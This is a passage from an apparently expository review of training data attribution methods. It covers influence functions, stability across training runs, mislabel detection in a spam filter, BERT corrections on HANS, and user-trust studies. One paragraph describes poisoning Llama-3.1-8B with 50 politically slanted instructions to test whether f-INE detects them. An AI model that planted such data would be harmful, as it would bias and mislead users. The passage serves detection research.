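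The reply also implies that an accurate explanation may not be useful. A person who asks why the model classified an image as a sunflower wants to know about the flower, so a list that depends on an invisible pattern of pixels may not help them. The security problem that worried Ghorbani and colleagues also remains, since an attacker could change the explanation without changing the prediction.

Stability does not prove faithfulness either. Comparing raw pixels would return the same list after every run because it ignores the model. Gradient cosine uses the model, but its correlation of 0.955 is probably due in large part to the labels, which largely determine which images score high or low in every run. This would explain why gradient cosine had a correlation of 0.963 on the letters while only 35 per cent of its top tenth recurred.

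A score that stays nearly the same across training runs can't accurately estimate an effect that changes a lot between them. On the digits, the true effects of deleting images had a correlation of 0.043 between runs. If a score were identical in every run, its average correlation with those effects over many runs could be no higher than the square root of 0.043, or about 0.21.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested this by training a two-layer network on 150 digits from three classes, using ten random starts and saving five late checkpoints from each. For every pair of a training and a test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. A small p-value means that the effect stands out from the noise, and pure noise would give an average p-value of about 0.5. The average p-value was 0.331 for leave-one-out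 retraining, 0.352 for influence functions and 0.003 for gradient cosine. They called gradient cosine overconfident and warned against methods that are "unreasonably stable" when the effect they estimate is not.

### Why this model, or why models like it?

Explaining why one model made a prediction is different from explaining why models trained on the same data tend to make it. Suppose that deleting an example raises the test loss by 0.3 in one run and lowers it by 0.1 in another. The average rise of 0.1 describes the training procedure but is wrong for both models.

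Ilyas and Engstrom built their method, MAGIC, to estimate how training examples affect one particular model. They fix the initial parameters and the data order, so that the result of training depends only on the data. If the order can vary, part of the prediction error comes from chance, and no attribution method can remove it. Averaging an example's effects across runs describes the training procedure, but the effect in a particular run can't be recovered from the average.

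Answers about a single model are also hard to get when the training run is long. *MathaMAGICal* reports that scores for a full run of an 86-million-parameter language model correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, while scores for 100-step stretches of a larger model's training correlated well.

The fish classifier, which uses frozen Inception features, and the hospital readmission model are both logistic regressions, so retraining either one on the same data gives the same model and the same list of influential examples. Pretraining Inception from another random start could change the fish classifier's list, though.

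Other uses need an answer about either the particular model or the data. The end user Barshan and colleagues had in mind, who doubts a prediction, is asking about the model that made it. So is someone who wants to contest a decision because it rests on poor training data, a use Nguyen and colleagues mention. But anyone who plans to change the data and train again needs an answer about the data. The hospital would collect more records of children only if the next model would otherwise fail in the same way. Similarly, K and Søgaard point out that examples flagged as mislabelled should also harm other models.

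Han and colleagues used influence functions to explain one BERT model's prediction on the manager and secretary pair, and also to find annotation artifacts, which are properties of a dataset. Influence scores from one model can be evidence that training on the dataset leads models to rely on word overlap. Confirming this would require repeating the analysis on several trained models, or testing several models on HANS, as McCoy and colleagues had done.

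### Influence as a distribution over training runs

Questions about the data concern every model that training could have produced. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats a training run as a random draw from a distribution of models and examines how removing an example would change that distribution.

On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose that deleting an example shifts the average test loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. A researcher would have to train 800 models with the example and 800 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error.

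Looking at the whole distribution of predictions across training runs also reveals examples that an average would miss. In a small regression task, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* identifies one data point whose removal shifts the average prediction most, and another whose removal barely shifts the average but makes the predictions vary far more between runs. On handwritten digits, the method found training images whose removal makes the results vary less, and retraining confirmed this.

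The same paper gives influence functions a new justification. It proves that, under some conditions, if you shift a trained model's parameters by the amount the influence formula predicts, the result is approximately a random draw from the models that training without the example would produce. The loss can have many minima, but training must converge to one of them.

Nguyen and colleagues had already objected that averaging the scores, as K and Søgaard proposed, ignores how much they vary. They recommend trusting an attribution only when the effect is large compared with the noise. Pairs of training and test images that met this standard were rare in their experiments but turned up consistently. The problem was worse with larger models. When only the data order varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining on the digits was 0.025 with the two-layer network and 0.786 with a vision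 transformer, a much larger image model.

Panda and colleagues give an example of two training points whose deletion has the same average effect on accuracy but different effects across runs. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. Someone who will train once should delete the first, and someone who will train many times and keep the best model should delete the second.

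Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily an observer could tell, from the result of training, whether the example had been in the data. The observer can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, so in general it takes a curve showing the trade-off between them to describe influence. They prove that when training consists of many similar steps, this curve approaches the one for telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, so the single number μ is enough to rank the examples. With μ = 1, an observer who draws the line halfway between the bell curves is wrong 31 per cent of the time, and with μ = 3, about 7 per cent.

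Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The f-INE algorithm instead uses a single training run. Throughout the run, it records dot products between the test example's gradient and the gradients of batches with and without the training example, then estimates μ from the two sets of values. This treats variation within a run as a substitute for most of the variation between runs, which is a substantial assumption.

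Panda and colleagues tested f-INE by adding 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to the training data of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. f-INE ranked more than 60 per cent of the added instructions in its top fifth, compared with 44 per cent for LESS, the cosine-based method of Xia and colleagues. The f-INE scores also varied 64 per cent less across three training runs. The ranking result is better evidence for f-INE, because a method can give stable scores without identifying the examples responsible for a model's behaviour.

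Some recent rankings are much more stable than those on the two-class tasks. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies tabular-data models trained on synthetic tasks. The influence rankings of individual tasks had a stability score of 0.85 across variants with different random seeds and checkpoints, and the rankings of tasks grouped by the mechanism that generated them scored 0.91. According to the paper, influence functions and TracIn can each give reproducible rankings but still differ on which tasks mattered.

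## Did the explanations help people or improve models?

An influence score can be useful even if it poorly predicts the effect of retraining or changes with the random seed. A rough ranking may still help an engineer find a bad label or choose examples worth training on again. Researchers mostly tested this with programs that simulated users. Only a few studies showed influential examples to real people, and most of those recorded how people felt about the model, not whether they judged it correctly.

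### Wrong labels in a spam filter's training data

Koh and Liang simulated an inspector correcting mislabelled emails in a spam filter's training data. The filter was a logistic regression on the words in each email, ignoring their order. They used Enron1, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, with 4,147 for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of the training emails. The inspector could check only some of the training emails and corrected every flipped label he found.

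The inspector checked the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random. In 40 repeats, each with different flipped labels, checking the same number of emails by self-influence found more of the flipped labels and gave a more accurate filter than either other order.

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on an email would rise if the model had trained without it. The rise is small for an ordinary email because many others teach the model the same thing. A mislabelled email usually has no such support, so the model fits its label only as far as that one email can pull the parameters. In logistic regression the score is

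self-influence = (1 − p_i)² × x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i

where p_i is the probability the model gives to the email's label and x_i is its list of features. Ranking emails by the first factor alone gives the same order as ranking them by loss, so the advantage over inspecting by loss must come from the second factor. That factor is large for emails with unusual words.

Suppose a mislabelled email contains several words that hardly any other email uses. The model can fit the wrong label by adjusting the weights of those words, and may give that label a probability of 0.7, for a loss of only 0.36. A correctly labelled but ambiguous email whose label gets a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, so someone checking emails in order of loss would see it first. If the second factor is 10 for the mislabelled email and 1 for the ambiguous one, their self-influence is 0.9 and 0.36, so ranking by self-influence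 puts the mislabelled email first.

Large gradients made raw influence return the same odd examples for every test input, but they are an advantage here because the inspector is looking for odd examples. Fully normalizing the gradients would make it impossible to rank the examples, since the cosine of any example's gradient with itself is 1.

The experiment favoured the method in other ways. The model was convex, the simulated inspector never made a mistake, and the wrong labels were scattered at random. Real labelling errors often follow a pattern. If annotators had mislabelled every newsletter from one company, the model would still learn the wrong label from the others when any one was removed. The loss on the removed email would hardly change, so its self-influence could be low.

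Self-influence also finds random errors in neural networks' training data. A forum post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out, how are they supposed to help?*, cites a result from Bae and colleagues in which 10 per cent of the MNIST digits had wrong labels. About 60 per cent of the mislabelled digits were in the top tenth by self-influence, compared with the 10 per cent expected from a random ranking. When the post first appeared, its author knew of almost no other outside evidence that the scores are informative about neural networks, except that the retrieved examples often look reasonable. More recently, *InfFeed* (2024) used influence functions to choose which automatically assigned labels human annotators should check.

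### Correcting a model with its own training data

Repairing a model takes many influence calculations, which were too slow for a model like BERT. In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) needed more than two hours to find the most influential of about 390,000 MNLI training pairs for one test pair, even with the first nine layers of BERT frozen. They sped this up by scoring only the training pairs closest to the test pair in the model's last layer, choosing faster settings for LiSSA, and splitting the work across GPUs. Scoring 1,000 pairs took about three minutes on one GPU and a minute and a half on four, 82 times as fast as the original search.

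The shortcut misses many influential examples. The 5,000 nearest neighbours included only about 20 per cent of the most influential pairs, so the nearest 1,000 can't include more. Guo and colleagues report correlations above 95 per cent between the fast and full scores, but these can only cover pairs that both versions scored. Their retraining check is more reassuring, because removing between 1 and 100 examples chosen by each version changed the loss by similar amounts.

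To correct the model's errors, they drew a small batch of labelled validation examples, called anchors, and found the training examples that most helped the model on them. They trained the model for a few more steps on those examples, then repeated the process with new anchors. Because this method requires labelled anchors, they compared it with training on the anchors directly.

| Data used for the extra training | Tested on | Gain over the original model | Gain over training on the anchors |
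|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI pairs the model had already seen | HANS | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| New HANS pairs | HANS | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| New ANLI pairs | ANLI | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviews from a different distribution | Little or none | Little or none |

(ANLI is a set of inference pairs that people wrote to fool existing models.)

The first row is the most interesting because the model improved without any new training data. Training on the harmful examples made it worse, as the scores predicted. But the gain is much smaller than the one McCoy and colleagues got by adding HANS-like pairs to the training data. On the HANS pairs that test lexical overlap in its general form, the loss fell but the accuracy did not improve. The anchors for HANS came from HANS itself, so the method needed labelled examples of the failure it was meant to correct. Guo and colleagues suspect that unrepresentative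 anchors caused the poor result on the Amazon reviews.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether influential examples explain a model's behaviour, using a second model in place of a person. They trained this simulator on the task model's predictions, then trained it further on the examples that were influential for one test input. The simulator became better at predicting the task model's output for that input. When the task model was wrong, the harmful examples helped the simulator most, because they had pushed the task model towards the wrong answer. This confirms that the scores have the right direction, since training on examples that favour an answer should make a similar model favour it too. It doesn't show that a person who read the same examples could predict the model's answer.

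Schioppa and colleagues later gave a reason why such corrections can work even when influence scores predict the results of retraining badly. An example's influence on the parameters fades as training continues, so its score is a poor guide to the result of a long training run but a better one over a few steps. They found that a few training steps on influential examples could correct wrong predictions in both text and image models.

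### One expert and a hundred examples

Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, added a person to this procedure. They suspected that some of the examples FastIF returned were irrelevant and a human could remove them. Using a BERT model trained on MNLI, they chose five validation pairs as anchors and retrieved up to 20 influential training pairs for each. An expert rated each retrieved pair from 1 to 5 for similarity to its anchor, meaning whether it shared the same shortcut or artifact. For each rating point, the researchers made ten altered copies of the pair by swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. They then trained the model on the copies.

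The experiment had eight configurations, each with or without the ratings, the copies and the hand-picked anchors. Without ratings, every pair counted as a 5. The table shows five of them, using 20 retrieved pairs per anchor and averaged over three models. Each cell gives the percentage correct on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs. The columns are the three shortcuts in HANS, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order (overlap), copies a continuous stretch of it (subsequence), or copies a complete grammatical unit (constituent).

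| Extra training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.3 | 99.0 / 5.7 |
| Random anchors, no copies, no ratings | 99.1 / 1.1 | 99.0 / 1.3 | 97.2 / 6.0 |
| Random anchors, copies, ratings | 98.1 / 2.1 | 98.5 / 4.2 | 97.2 / 19.2 |
| Hand-picked anchors, copies, no ratings | 99.3 / 3.8 | 99.2 / 4.0 | 95.0 / 32.3 |
| Hand-picked anchors, copies, ratings | 92.7 / 20.8 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 90.8 / 41.6 |

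With everything included, average accuracy on HANS rose from 51 to 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without the ratings. The ratings can't have helped by adding data, because an unrated pair already got the maximum of 50 copies. On overlap pairs, the model gained about 20 points on the non-entailed half and lost 7 on the entailed half, so it hadn't just become readier to answer "non-entailment". But it got most non-entailed pairs wrong in every category, so it still did worse than guessing on them.

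The second row is meant to reproduce Guo and colleagues' procedure, but it showed no improvement. One likely reason is that its anchors were five random MNLI pairs, while Guo and colleagues used HANS pairs and repeated the process many times. The ratings also made little difference with random anchors, because the expert found most of the retrieved pairs hard to compare with those anchors.

HILDIF is the clearest case from the period of a person using influence scores to improve a model, but it involved only one expert, who knew the flaw in advance. All eight configurations used influence scores to retrieve the examples, but a program that returned MNLI pairs with high overlap, or a search of the model's embeddings, might have found equally good ones. Zylberajch and colleagues made only one round of corrections and suggested involving more users to reduce individual bias.

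A related system lets the person correct the data instead of adjusting how much each example counts. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes this system, CINCER. When the model flags a new example's label as possibly wrong, CINCER uses influence functions to find the training examples that led to the flag. The person can then relabel the new example, the old ones, or both.

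### Choosing training data for another task

If influence scores can separate helpful training examples from harmful ones, training without the harmful ones should improve a model. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) tested this by training RoBERTa on SNLI, scoring every SNLI example by its influence on MNLI validation loss, and training again on the examples with positive scores, about 40 per cent of the set. They also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring 25, 50 and 75 per cent, the middle 25 and 50 per cent, all the harmful examples, and random subsets.

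Kocijan and Bowman found that training on only the helpful examples greatly reduced accuracy, even though they tested on the same MNLI data they had used to choose the examples. Training on only the harmful examples reduced it about as much. Both subsets did clearly worse than a random one, while the middle-ranked examples did as well as random or slightly better. No subset beat the full training set, and retuning the training settings for the smaller sets made little or no difference.

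The scores evidently contained some information, since meaningless scores would have done as well as random selection. Kocijan and Bowman read through the filtered data but saw no pattern, and left the result unexplained. Outlier dominance could be the reason. If high-loss examples collected at both ends of the ranking, either end would have consisted of odd or mislabelled pairs, with the ordinary ones in the middle. Discarding more than half of the training set is also a much larger change than the formula assumes.

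Later results fit this explanation, since Xia and colleagues selected better training data with gradient cosine than with the dot product. *A Data Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2023) measures the effect of the source data more directly, by estimating how predictions on the new task would change if particular source examples were included or left out. It also cites several earlier findings that removing some classes from the source data can improve the result.

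*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most of the settings it tested, and suggests that earlier successes on such models were probably specific to the chosen case studies. One explanation it gives, which would apply even if the inverse Hessian were exact, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which do not necessarily change the model's behavior.

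### A flaw that the user doesn't suspect

The expert in the HILDIF experiment knew about word overlap, and Koh and Liang knew that their hospital data lacked children. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also work for someone who doesn't already suspect a problem. They took measurements on X-rays and ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model.

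The participants assessed a dog-breed classifier that either did or did not rely on a planted signal. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that such signals might exist. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

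| Explanation | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

(TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a stripe.)

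A useful explanation should lower the rating of the flawed model but not of the sound one. Among participants who had not been warned, influence rankings lowered both ratings from 4 to 3, which made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart. A warning didn't help participants who saw influence rankings. Only warned participants who saw concept scores rejected the flawed model.

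Adebayo and colleagues thought influence scores would be unreliable for deep networks, so they trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the scores on the linear models instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. The poor result may therefore be partly due to the imitation, although two other ways of ranking training examples gave similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76.

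Even with perfect scores, the user would have to pick a test image that contains the signal and then notice the signal in the retrieved images. Highlighting the important parts of those images, as combined feature and instance attribution does, could help the user notice the signal but not pick the test image.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic: according to its subtitle, some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It offers a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the signal is unknown. Such a measure can show that explanations of flawed and sound models differ, whereas the study with 200 participants tested whether people notice the difference.

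### Trust and correct judgement

Researchers can easily measure trust with a rating scale, but an explanation that raises trust is useful only if the trust is deserved. They also have to record whether people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues measured trust in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*. Their 22 participants, mainly researchers and students, played a water company manager deciding whether to replace a pipe that a neural network had predicted would fail. Participants were told that the model was 90 or 55 per cent accurate, then saw a chart comparing the pipe with the ten training pipes ranked highest by influence, the ten ranked lowest, both sets, or neither. After each decision they rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9.

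With the accurate model, participants trusted the prediction more when they saw the top ten pipes, alone or with the bottom ten, than when they saw none. With the 55 per cent model, the charts made no significant difference. *Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019) reports the same pattern. Participants already knew how accurate each model was and may have discounted the weak one for that reason alone, so the pattern doesn't show that the charts helped them place their trust well. Zhou and colleagues analysed the ratings, skin conductance and blood flow in the finger, but not whether the decisions about the pipes were right.

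They also described the highest-ranked pipes as the most similar to the test pipe and the lowest-ranked as the least similar. But the lowest examples in a full ranking are the most harmful ones, not the irrelevant ones, and the participants were judging resemblance instead of influence.

Larger studies used examples chosen without influence scores. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a program guesses what the user is drawing. When the program failed, some users saw training drawings of what they had meant to draw, and others saw similar drawings from other classes. The first group felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. The similar drawings from other classes didn't always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they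 exposed its limits. The study again measured perception, just after the program had made a mistake.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) shows how such perceptions can mislead. In two experiments, 349 people judged a classifier of handwritten digits, and some of them saw similar past cases as explanations. Those who saw the cases rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct. A plausible reason is that a badly written 4 labelled as a 9 seems more reasonable beside a training 9 that looks like it. Such examples do well on the class-match tests of Hanawa and colleagues because they have the label the model predicted. Participants still trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above about 4 per cent.

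*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring correct judgement. It defines appropriate trust as following a classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In the study, 33 participants saw example instances as images or as charts of their features, arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. People with explanations made better decisions than either the people or the classifier alone, but explanations that were hard to understand could lead to misplaced trust. The examples were not ranked by influence, so the study does not show whether influence scores choose good ones.

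Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* that nobody had yet asked potential users what they wanted from such methods. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous driving, then surveyed 31 model developers. They found that the main potential users were developers, rather than the people who receive a model's predictions, for whom Barshan and colleagues had designed relative influence. The developers wanted stable explanations that could follow their own hunches during debugging, and they generally preferred to learn the effect of a group of training examples instead of a single one. Most early influence explanations instead listed individual examples, and the list could change when the model was trained again.
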